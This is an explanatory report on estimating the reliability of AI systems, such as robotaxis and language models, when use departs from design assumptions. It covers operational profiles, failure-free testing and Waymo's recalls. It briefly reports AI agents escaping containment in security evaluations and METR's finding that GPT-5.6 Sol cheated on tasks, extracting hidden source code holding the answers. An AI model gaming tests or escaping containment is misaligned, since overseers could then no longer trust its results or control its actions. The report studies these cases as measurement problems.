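# Assessing the Reliability of AI Systems in Situations Unforeseen at Design Time

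## What reliability means and what counts as an unforeseen situation

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its filing with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

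Engineers assess a system's reliability by estimating how often it will fail in use. They developed this practice for hardware, extended it to software such as that in nuclear protection systems, and now apply it to systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as driverless cars, image classifiers and large language models. Each estimate is based on evidence from particular conditions and holds for those conditions. A robotaxi will eventually encounter other conditions, in which its past record may be a poor guide to how it will behave.

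### Definitions

Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job without failure over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives nearly the same definition for software in general. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, single out failure, time and environment as the elements an assessor has to specify. Time may be measured in units other than hours, such as miles for a car or the number of times another program calls an algorithm. Reliability differs from safety, which concerns harm, because a system can fail often without hurting anyone.

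A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as a trip, a diagnosis or a task. Where a demand begins and ends depends on the task. For a narrow service, one prompt and its response may count as a demand, as Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, but a chatbot may need several turns to settle a billing dispute. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with several language models working together, defines a demand as one complete input to the whole workflow.

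The operational profile is the set of situations that a system meets in use, together with how often each occurs. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand picked at random from that profile:

pfd = Σ p(x) · fail(x)

The sum runs over all situations x, where p(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and fail(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. If x is a class of situations, fail(x) is the share of demands in that class on which the system fails. If demands are independent and the pfd stays constant, reliability over n demands is (1 − pfd)ⁿ, so a system with a pfd of one in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of handling 1,000 demands without a failure.

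One of the two quantities in the sum describes the system, and the other describes its surroundings. Two people running the same program can therefore face different chances of failure, which is why Zhao calls reliability user-specific.

Developers of driverless cars also declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which they say the system should work. An assessor needs both this domain, which sets a boundary, and the operational profile, which assigns weights to the conditions inside it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an enlarged domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to the state's utilities regulator. The flooded road was evidently inside Waymo's approved scope of operation on the morning of 20 April, since the company changed that scope the same day to exclude more conditions of that kind.

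### Four kinds of unforeseen situation

An unforeseen situation is one that the designers' operational profile leaves out or gives a badly wrong frequency, though somebody may well have imagined it. The profile can go wrong in four ways, and real incidents often involve more than one.

Designers may list a condition but misjudge how often it occurs. In an evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A user would get about 84% right answers if four-fifths of the questions were like those in the easier set, but about 62% if the mix were reversed, with no change to the model. (These mixes are illustrative, as they were in the original evaluation.) Similarly, a single dark traffic light is a familiar road hazard, but the 2025 power cut in San Francisco made dark lights common for a while. Some robotaxis shut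 down during the power cut, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The list may include each condition but not their combination. The car in the April incident could detect floodwater and routinely drove on fast roads. According to Waymo's filing, the defect involved the two together: when it met floodwater on a higher-speed road, the vehicle "may slow but not stop". The filing does not list the situations that Waymo had analysed beforehand, so we can only infer that this combination was missing. A later recall looks similar. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo recalled its driving software in November 2026 after a collision in which a car had followed a traffic officer's directions and then something briefly obstructed the officer.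 Combinations also quickly outnumber conditions, since thirty listed conditions form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

There are also factors that nobody listed. Outsiders seldom see the list, so examples are hard to prove, but the police "traffic break" is a plausible example. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars join a freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across every lane so that no one can pass. Hogan was confused the first time but still stayed behind the police car, whereas a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past in November 2026. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point to a different kind of case, cyber-security evaluations in which AI agents defeated their containment or used an available connection to affect real systems. A tester who assumed the test environment was sealed would not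 have listed that possibility.

Finally, the system may change, or people may change how they behave around it. Waymo's cars already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles when, on 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes registered as blocking the bus, and it then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event to 22 September and lists 12 citations and no collisions. School buses had not changed, but the evidence about how the cars behaved near them was out of date from the day the new software went on the road.

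People's behaviour can shift in the same way. Zhou and colleagues, whose findings Zhao summarises, compared several families of language models and found that the versions adapted to follow instructions were right more often, but also declined fewer questions and produced more plausible wrong answers. Human participants overlooked some of these errors. An assessor who assumed that users would catch mistakes as often as before would overstate the reliability of the human and the model together.

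### Chance variation and ignorance of the conditions

Some invented numbers show why a longer test may not help. Suppose a robotaxi fails on one in 10 trips that encounter a flooded fast road, and on one in 100,000 other trips. If the designers think such floods affect one trip in a million, they will calculate a pfd of about 1 in 100,000. If floods in fact affect one trip in a thousand, the actual pfd is about 11 in 100,000.

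If the tester runs trips that match the designers' profile, a million trips should produce about 10 failures, give or take 3, and 100 million should produce about 1,010, give or take 32. The extra trips reduce the statistical error from roughly a third of the estimate to about 3%, but the estimate converges on a failure rate eleven times too low.

The "give or take" is chance variation in which demands came up in this run of tests, and more data averages it out. The factor of eleven comes from ignorance of the conditions, and more data of the same sort doesn't reduce it. Zhao adds two other errors that survive a larger sample, a biased judge of what counts as failure and a false assumption that observations are independent. Two thousand linked observations can carry far less information than the same number of independent ones. The usual calculation for image classifiers is also vulnerable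 to ignorance of the conditions, since it assumes that the test set statistically represents the operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) states this assumption explicitly.

A log of real trips will eventually correct a wrong estimate of how often a condition occurs, provided that the condition appears in the log and future trips resemble the logged ones. But a rare condition can take a long time to appear. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), so its fleet encounters a situation that arises once in a million trips about every two weeks. A test fleet making 1,000 trips a week would encounter it about once every 19 years on average, which is one reason why even careful testing before release has limits.

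### Why learned systems are harder to assess than mechanical parts

Steel bolts fail through wear, corrosion and random differences in manufacture. Engineers can specify the load each bolt must bear, and a bolt's behaviour usually varies smoothly with that load. One bolt can break while the one next to it holds.

Ordinary software already departs from this picture because it does not wear out. In a fixed, deterministic program, a design fault causes a failure every time its triggering input and state occur, and only then, so the failure rate depends on how often they occur. Adams studied nine large IBM products and found that about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that appears, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years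 lowers it by 0.2. But in an unforeseen situation, a new pattern of use can cause a 5,000-year fault to appear every five years.

Learning from examples makes the problem worse, because nobody wrote down the rules that the system follows. Pan and colleagues observe that older expert systems had explicit rules that an engineer could inspect. In a learned system, the training data partly defines the intended conditions. Hong and colleagues give the example of an object absent from the training set. The system may fail to recognise it, so the object lies outside the intended conditions, whether or not anyone meant to exclude it. They attribute many prediction errors to distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs in training or testing and the mix in use.

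There is also no complete specification to test against. A protection system in a power plant has a written function, and an assessor can check each response against it. Driving has a highway code, but Hogan is right that much of driving is social. For example, drivers wave each other through and improvise an order when the traffic lights are out. For language models, people can disagree even about what counts as a failure. Raters may disagree about whether the tone of an email is acceptable, and a refusal to answer may or may not meet the user's needs. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the question to a person. That seems sensible, but a user with a deadline might disagree.

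Small changes in the input can also alter the output abruptly. A calculator that ignores spaces gives the same answer however the user spaces the sum. According to Zhao, Sclar and colleagues changed the format of prompts without changing their meaning, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points. This was their most extreme result, on an old model, and it doesn't show how often users would hit a bad format. Still, a correct answer to one wording of a prompt is weak evidence that the model will answer another wording correctly.

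Identical copies of a system also share the same faults. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that in Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car mispredicted the movement of a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle and hit it, and that a second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The resulting recall covers 3,871 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the share with the defect as 100%.

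Engineers commonly guard against failure by adding a second unit, but this doesn't protect against faults that both units share. If two independent checkers each miss one error in 100, both miss the same error one time in 10,000. But if both are copies of one model and miss the same errors, the pair is no better than a single checker. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong rate of joint failure.

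### What an assessor can still deliver

Assessment is still useful, but a reliability figure is worth little unless its conditions are stated. Zhao offers a model for a claim with such conditions, using a customer-support chatbot. The operator accepts a given version for billing disputes, with customers represented by a stated profile, only if the assessor is 95% confident that the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. Serious failures might include materially wrong billing advice or the disclosure of private account details. The claim lapses after a stated period or if the service changes beyond stated limits. The threshold is hypothetical, but stating the conditions lets a reader see when the claim no longer applies.

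An assessor can also quantify part of the ignorance. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses the imprecise Dirichlet model to give a range, rather than a single estimate, for how often each class of demand occurs. If m out of M logged demands fell into a class, the model places the chance that the next demand falls there between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight that the assessor gives to beliefs formed before seeing the log. With s = 2 and a log of 1,000 trips, none of them on a flooded fast road, the chance that the next trip is on such a road ranges from zero to about 0.2%. With the invented failure rates above, the pfd could then be anything from 1 to about 21 in 100,000. A log of 10,000 trips with no such flood would lower the top of the pfd range to about 3 in 100,000. A decision-maker can use the width of the range to judge how much the missing knowledge matters, but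 only if the log comes from the conditions of future use and someone can estimate how the system would perform in a class that it has never met.

Where that last condition fails, the only option left is to limit the harm. Waymo had no finished software remedy for floods when it filed its recall. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with an elevated risk of a flooded fast road. Such a restriction lowers p(x) for the dangerous situation and doesn't require an estimate of fail(x). But someone has to know which situation to avoid, so Waymo could impose this one only after the first flooded road. For a factor that nobody has listed, the limits have to be general, such as fewer vehicles, lower speeds or a person who can step in.

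## Stating the reliability claim when the conditions are disputed

A developer, a regulator and a customer can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a system is reliable enough. They may expect different conditions of use, or count different events as failures. They can have much of this argument before testing begins if they write down the claim the tests should support.

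### Writing a testable claim

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that an assessor should start from the decision at hand and then work out what evidence it needs, rather than start from whatever data exist. Their example is California, which for years had companies that tested driverless cars report their mileage and their "disengagements", the occasions on which the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. The state did not intend these reports for comparing companies, which chose their own routes and vehicles. The reports also left out simulation and tests on private roads. Offering a low disengagement count as proof of safety would be an example of what *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls "target substitution", which means replacing a hard question with an easier one.

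The assessor first defines failure precisely enough that two people reading the same log would count the same events, and sorts failures by severity. The definition can change the result a good deal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison by Kusano and colleagues covering 7.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. The cars' rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below a human benchmark, but their rate of police-reported crashes was only 55% below. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that a single average can also lump a formatting error together with a deleted file. The log should therefore show which kind of failure occurred. If it doesn't, the assessor can use the conservative bounds derived in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle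 Software* (2026).

The claim also needs a unit of exposure. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that the unit for a driverless car could be a trip, a mile, a mission or a single traffic scenario. The assessor should pick one that roughly fits the usual assumptions of independence and a constant chance of failure. Consecutive miles of one trip share the same weather and often the same road, so the trip is a safer choice than the mile. But trips vary in length. One failure in 10,000 trips means one in 50,000 miles if trips average five miles, and one in 200,000 miles if they average 20. A count with no unit is worse. Lin and colleagues observe that NHTSA's crash reports don't relate crashes to miles driven, and that several reports may describe the same crash.

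The assessor then lists the conditions and gives each a share of the demands. A natural starting point is the developer's statement of the system's intended use, which the law may already require. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) recommends turning what people in a particular setting expect of the system into explicit targets for measurement, and *CIRCLE* (2026) places this step before designing any test.

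An assessor must also be able to tell which condition a demand belongs to without knowing the right answer. *More Agents, More Reliable?* reports an experiment in which language models read official hazard statements for chemicals, and it divides the chemicals into those with one statement and those with several. This division works for test cases, but a user looking up a new chemical doesn't yet know how many statements it has, so sorting a usage log this way would require a stand-in such as the size of the molecule.

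The threshold is the highest failure probability that the parties will accept, and the confidence level is how sure the assessor must be that the system stays below it. Both depend on the use. *Measuring Reliability*, a training card from a UK defence research project meant to prompt discussion, suggests that combat may demand a much higher standard than training, and that a system replacing people should at least match them. The parties then have to specify which people. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which property-damage and injury claims were 88% and 92% below those for the overall driving population. Against the newest human-driven vehicles, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The difference is small here, but it could determine whether a system only slightly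 better than people meets the standard.

Finally, the claim lists who may change each of these entries. The operator usually holds the logs, so assessing the system without the operator would often be impossible. But an operator who can redefine failure or change the comparison group after the results are in can make a failing system pass. Lin and colleagues recommend disclosing the definitions and methods, and letting outsiders replicate or audit the analysis where possible. They also advise deciding before launch what to record, because some information cannot be recovered later. They have not yet tried their proposed scheme on a real evaluation.

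*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a way to renew a claim after a change in use by monitoring the operational profile and, when it shifts, running more tests until the estimated risk is back at the agreed level.

For an invented robotaxi service, the finished claim might read as follows:

> From January to June, software version 7 will fail on fewer than one in 10,000 trips within the city limits. A failure is any collision, or any stop that blocks traffic for more than two minutes. The claim assumes that 94.9% of trips take place in dry weather, 5% in rain and 0.1% during signal outages. The assessor must be 95% confident that the claim is true. Only the city's transport department may change the definition of failure, the assumed shares of trips or the threshold.

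### The reference class problem

The list of conditions raises an old problem in probability theory. A single trip may be in the rain, at night, on a freeway and in San Francisco, and the system may have a different failure rate for each of these classes of trip. It is then unclear which rate to use as the chance that this trip will fail. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class.

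*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a rodeo that many people entered without paying. Alfred, a Canadian and former Boy Scout, was there. Of everyone present, 99% hadn't paid, compared with 33% of the Canadians and 10% of the former Scouts. All three figures are accurate, but each gives a different chance that Alfred didn't pay. Using the narrowest class doesn't settle the question, because Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout and there is nobody else to average over. In general, narrower classes resemble the case more closely but contain less data. Statistical methods can estimate the rate in any class that is large enough, but they can't determine which class is relevant.

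Treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not help either. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have versions of the same difficulty. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) holds that modellers construct probabilities, and denies that there is a real problem. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) suggests that the freedom to choose how to group cases need not be a problem to solve. Both papers may be right about the philosophy, but the parties to a reliability claim still have to agree on a grouping or accept several answers.

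Roth and Tolbert show that large numbers of predictions can settle part of the dispute. Suppose two assessors each have a model that predicts the chance of failure on every trip. Both models match the observed failure rates in all the classes checked so far, yet they disagree about many individual trips. The assessors can form a new class from the trips on which one model predicts a clearly higher chance than the other. The observed failure rate in that class can't match both predictions, so at least one model is wrong and its owner can correct it. With enough data, repeating this process leaves the models disagreeing on at most a small share of trips.

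However, the method relies on samples from a fixed population of trips. It can show whose model is better for the trips the fleet has made, but not how many signal outages there will be next winter.

The purpose of the assessment usually decides which class matters. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* gives the example of a vendor who wants to know a model's reliability across all tasks, a programmer who cares about coding, and a Python developer who cares only about Python. The insurer of a robotaxi fleet needs the average reliability over all trips, while residents of a district with frequent power cuts have more reason to care about reliability during power cuts.

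### One system, two verdicts

Suppose a robotaxi company and a city agree on the system's failure rates and on a threshold of 100 failures per million trips. They disagree only about the conditions. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Failure rate | Company's share of trips | Failures per million trips | City's share of trips | Failures per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weather | 1 in 100,000 | 94.9% | 9.5 | 79% | 7.9 |
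| Rain | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5 | 20% | 20 |
| Signal outage | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| All trips | | 100% | 24.5 | 100% | 127.9 |

The probability of failure per trip is about 0.000024 under the company's profile and about 0.00013 under the city's, so the system passes under the company's profile but fails under the city's. At half a million trips a week, the company would expect about 12 failures a week and the city about 64.

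The table also shows that the two sides can stop arguing about rain and look for evidence on how often outages occur. They are far apart on rain, but rain alone can't change the verdict. Even if it rained on every trip, the failure rate without outages would only just reach 0.0001. Outages affect 1% of trips in the city's profile and cause 78% of the failures. If a fifth of trips take place in rain, the system fails the threshold once outages affect more than about 0.72% of trips, and that limit rises only to about 0.86% if a twentieth do.

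### Disputes about what counts as failure

The parties may agree on the conditions and still disagree about whether the system succeeded. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it set out to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

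Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

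The appropriate rule depends on the claim. An employer who wants to know whether the model will do a job as instructed should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means might count some cheating as success, although finding the answer to a test doesn't show that the model could have done the work. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating is harder to defend, because it removes tasks according to how the model behaved on them. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a claim about an agent should also specify the instructions.

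OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR published all three figures, which let readers see how much the result depended on the scoring rule.

### Why an agent's profile is open-ended

GPT-5.6 Sol was working as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps using software tools. An operational profile for such a system is difficult to write because users can request almost anything in their own words, and the websites and programs the agent uses may change without notice.

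The agent's actions also affect which situations it faces next. If it opens the wrong page or deletes a file at step three, it faces a situation at step four that no user asked for. A new version of the model may make different choices and so face a different mix of situations, even if users' requests stay the same. A robotaxi also affects its surroundings, but its actions don't change the layout of the streets.

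This undermines the usual statistics. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* limits its method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory and tool use can make the outcome of one task depend on earlier ones. In the hazard-statement system in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, one agent finds a chemical's web page, another captures it as images, and a third reads the images. An early agent can pass on an error that looks normal. The researchers tested the third agent on saved copies of the correct pages, so their figures measure how well it reads those pages, not how the full chain performs on a live website.

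An assessor could add a class for "everything else", but if they know nothing about how the agent performs there, the cautious assumption is that it always fails. This class alone would then reach a failure threshold of 0.0001 even if it contained only one demand in 10,000. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) also warns that important future conditions may be unforeseeable. A strong claim about an agent therefore has to be narrow, covering named tasks, a fixed set of tools, a fresh session for each task and a limit on the number of steps. For a general-purpose assistant, the claim will have to be much weaker.

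### Four ways to handle a disputed profile

If the company and the city can't agree on the shares, someone still has to decide whether the robotaxis may run. Accepting the developer's profile is simplest, and the developer often has the best logs, but it has an interest in the answer. The company gets its permit, and if it has underestimated outages, the harm falls on people who travel or live where signals often fail. An outside check of the logs would help, though it can't reveal conditions the fleet hasn't yet met.

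A regulator can instead set one profile for every company. This makes results comparable and takes the choice away from the companies, which stand to gain from it. The regulator needs data and staff to build the profile, and must keep revising it as new roads and roadworks change driving conditions. A standard profile favours companies whose systems suit it, and may be unfair to a service that runs only in dry suburbs. Developers will also concentrate on the conditions it weights heavily, so if the profile is wrong, every company may make the same mistake. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) gives a numerical example in which a tester who plans around the wrong profile ends up with significantly less reliable software than was possible.

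Another option is to publish the failure rate for each condition and let readers weight the rates by how often they expect each condition to occur. This is the most informative option, but it helps customers who know their own conditions, such as an insurer with years of records, much more than it helps a passenger. It also requires enough tests in each condition, which is hard for rare ones. Under the company's profile, a million trips would include only about 1,000 during outages, with about 10 failures. The developer can still make the system look better by grouping conditions broadly, for example by combining drizzle with storms.

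Separate results can sometimes make the dispute irrelevant. If the service stopped during signal outages, the failure rate on the remaining trips would be about 15 per million under the company's profile and 28 under the city's. Both are well below the threshold, so the two sides could agree on this restriction without agreeing on how common outages are. The restriction would work only if the cars could recognise an outage and safely handle trips already under way.

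The most cautious option is to judge the system by its worst result over all plausible profiles. If the plausible range is 5% to 20% for rain and 0.1% to 1% for outages, the worst case is the city's profile, and the system fails. This favours the people who would suffer from a failure, and it gives the developer a reason to collect better evidence. But it can keep out a system that would have done well in practice, perhaps better than the drivers it would replace. It also shifts the dispute to which profiles are plausible. If someone persuades the regulator that outages could affect 3% of trips, the worst case rises to about 328 failures per million. With no limit on the shares, the worst case is that every trip takes place during an outage, and the failure rate is one in 100.

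A range of profiles can also show what evidence to collect next. *More Agents, More Reliable?* assumed that 20% of the chemicals in its test had a single hazard statement. With three models voting on each answer, the estimated failure probability ranged from about 3.6% to 6.2%, a spread of 2.6 percentage points. Letting the 20% share vary from 5% to 35% widened the spread to 3.8 points. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited testing of the models, so further testing would help more than a better usage log. The calculation also understates the uncertainty from testing, because it treated repeated runs on nine chemicals as independent. In the robotaxi example, the failure rates are known and all the uncertainty is about usage, so the money should be spent on researching the history of power cuts.

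For a decision that affects the public, it is probably best to publish the results for each condition and apply the threshold to the worst case over an agreed range. The parties should settle that range before anyone sees the failure rates, because afterwards both sides will know that the permit depends on whether outages affect more than about 0.7% of trips, and will choose their estimates accordingly.

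## Calculating what failure-free testing can show

Suppose the robotaxi company and the city have agreed that the assessor must be 95% confident that fewer than one trip in 10,000 will fail. The company makes its test trips and none fails. The assessor now has to work out how many failure-free trips are enough, and what remains uncertain after them.

### The rule of three

If the probability of failure on demand is p and the demands are independent, the chance of completing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

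(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To support a claim of one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean trips (exactly 29,956). For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the company needs about 46,000. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 includes a table with the same figures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table in order to criticise it.

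Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a system with a failure rate above the bound would get through a test this long without failing at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the system meets the target, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

Good systems can often fail this test too. A robotaxi that fails once in 20,000 trips fails half as often as the claim allows, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a failure. One that fails once in 100,000 trips has a 74% chance. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a system much better than it promises, or plan a longer test that allows one failure. With one failure in n trips, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the longer test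 needs about 47,000 trips. The company has to choose this plan before testing starts, and if it repairs the software partway through, it can't count the earlier trips.

The trips must also be independent and come from the agreed mix of conditions. A fleet making half a million trips a week completes 30,000 in about ten hours, but if those hours all fall on one dry day, the sample includes no trips in rain. Even a properly mixed sample that supports the claim about the average trip provides little evidence about rare conditions. In the company's profile, 0.1% of trips occur during signal outages, so 30,000 trips include about 30 during an outage, and 30 trips without a failure only show that the failure rate in an outage is below about one in 10.

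### What a clean record predicts

A passenger may care less about a bound on the failure rate than about how long the good run will last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for an observer who knows nearly nothing about the system beforehand. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, and they represent ignorance by giving every value of λ equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem turns those equal weights into the density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. For a known λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the density gives

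P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. By the same calculation, after 30,000 robotaxi trips without a failure, a fleet making half a million trips a week has about a 6% chance of getting through its next week without one.

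Littlewood and Strigini admit that equal weights don't realistically represent anyone's beliefs. A more common way to express ignorance doesn't work when there are no failures, because the resulting probabilities don't add up to one. So they also asked what an observer with real prior beliefs would need. Suppose the requirement is a 50% chance of running for a million hours, and the system runs for 1,000 hours in testing without failing. In one of their examples, the observer who ends up satisfied already gave the system a 46% chance of running for a million hours before the test began, so the test hardly changed their belief.

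An assessor could try to justify such a strong prior by pointing to the developer's methods. If those methods delivered the required reliability on all of n earlier projects, and the assessor again starts from ignorance, the chance that they succeed on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the chance of failure is still 10%, assuming the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini expected good methods and a long failure-free test together to give more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

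### Diminishing returns from debugging

Most test programmes do find failures, and the developers repair the faults behind them. Reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean |
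|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew nearly twelvefold while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the developers remove those first. The faults that remain take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

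Most of these models also assume that repairs work, but a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood and Strigini saw only one way to gain confidence in a repair, running the repaired program for a long time without a failure, which brings the assessor back to the rule of three. Waymo's school-bus recall shows the danger for a learned system, since the fault arrived with a software update. For similar reasons, Zhao and colleagues accept a falling trend in disengagements for planning a test programme but reject it as a basis for safety claims.

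### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Regulators ask that each critical system in a civil airliner fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that nobody can demonstrate figures of this kind by experiment. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

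They then considered two possible shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from reliability growth. In an earlier experiment, successive repairs had reduced one program's probability of failure per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach one failure in a billion hours, even for a slow system handling one input a minute. Finding the last of these faults would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from 19 to 66 years.

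The other shortcut was redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of the program, and the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If the system receives one input a second and each version fails independently on one input in a million, the probability of system failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. To prove independence, a tester would have to measure how often two versions fail together. These joint failures must be extremely rare for the system to meet its target, so measuring them would take as long as testing the whole system.

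In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars' death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

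Zhao and colleagues object that this approach leaves out everything known about a car before it goes on the road, such as evidence about a simple, separate subsystem that brings it to a safe stop. They propose their own method, conservative Bayesian inference, for adding such knowledge cautiously. The original approach also treats the failure rate as constant, although companies keep changing both the software and where they drive. Still, they agree that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

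### What Waymo's record can and can't settle

Waymo has now driven about as far as RAND's calculation requires, though it did so by carrying passengers and not by testing before release. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its published percentages and differences imply roughly these counts:

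| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The upper two rows have plenty of data. Three serious crashes are enough to support a conclusion because the comparison is with 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, which would still be a reduction of 85%.

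Dividing the data further, by city or type of crash, soon leaves too few crashes to support firm conclusions. Waymo's cars have had no serious crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but they have driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes on average over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by chance. Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected for human drivers, but this difference is not statistically significant.

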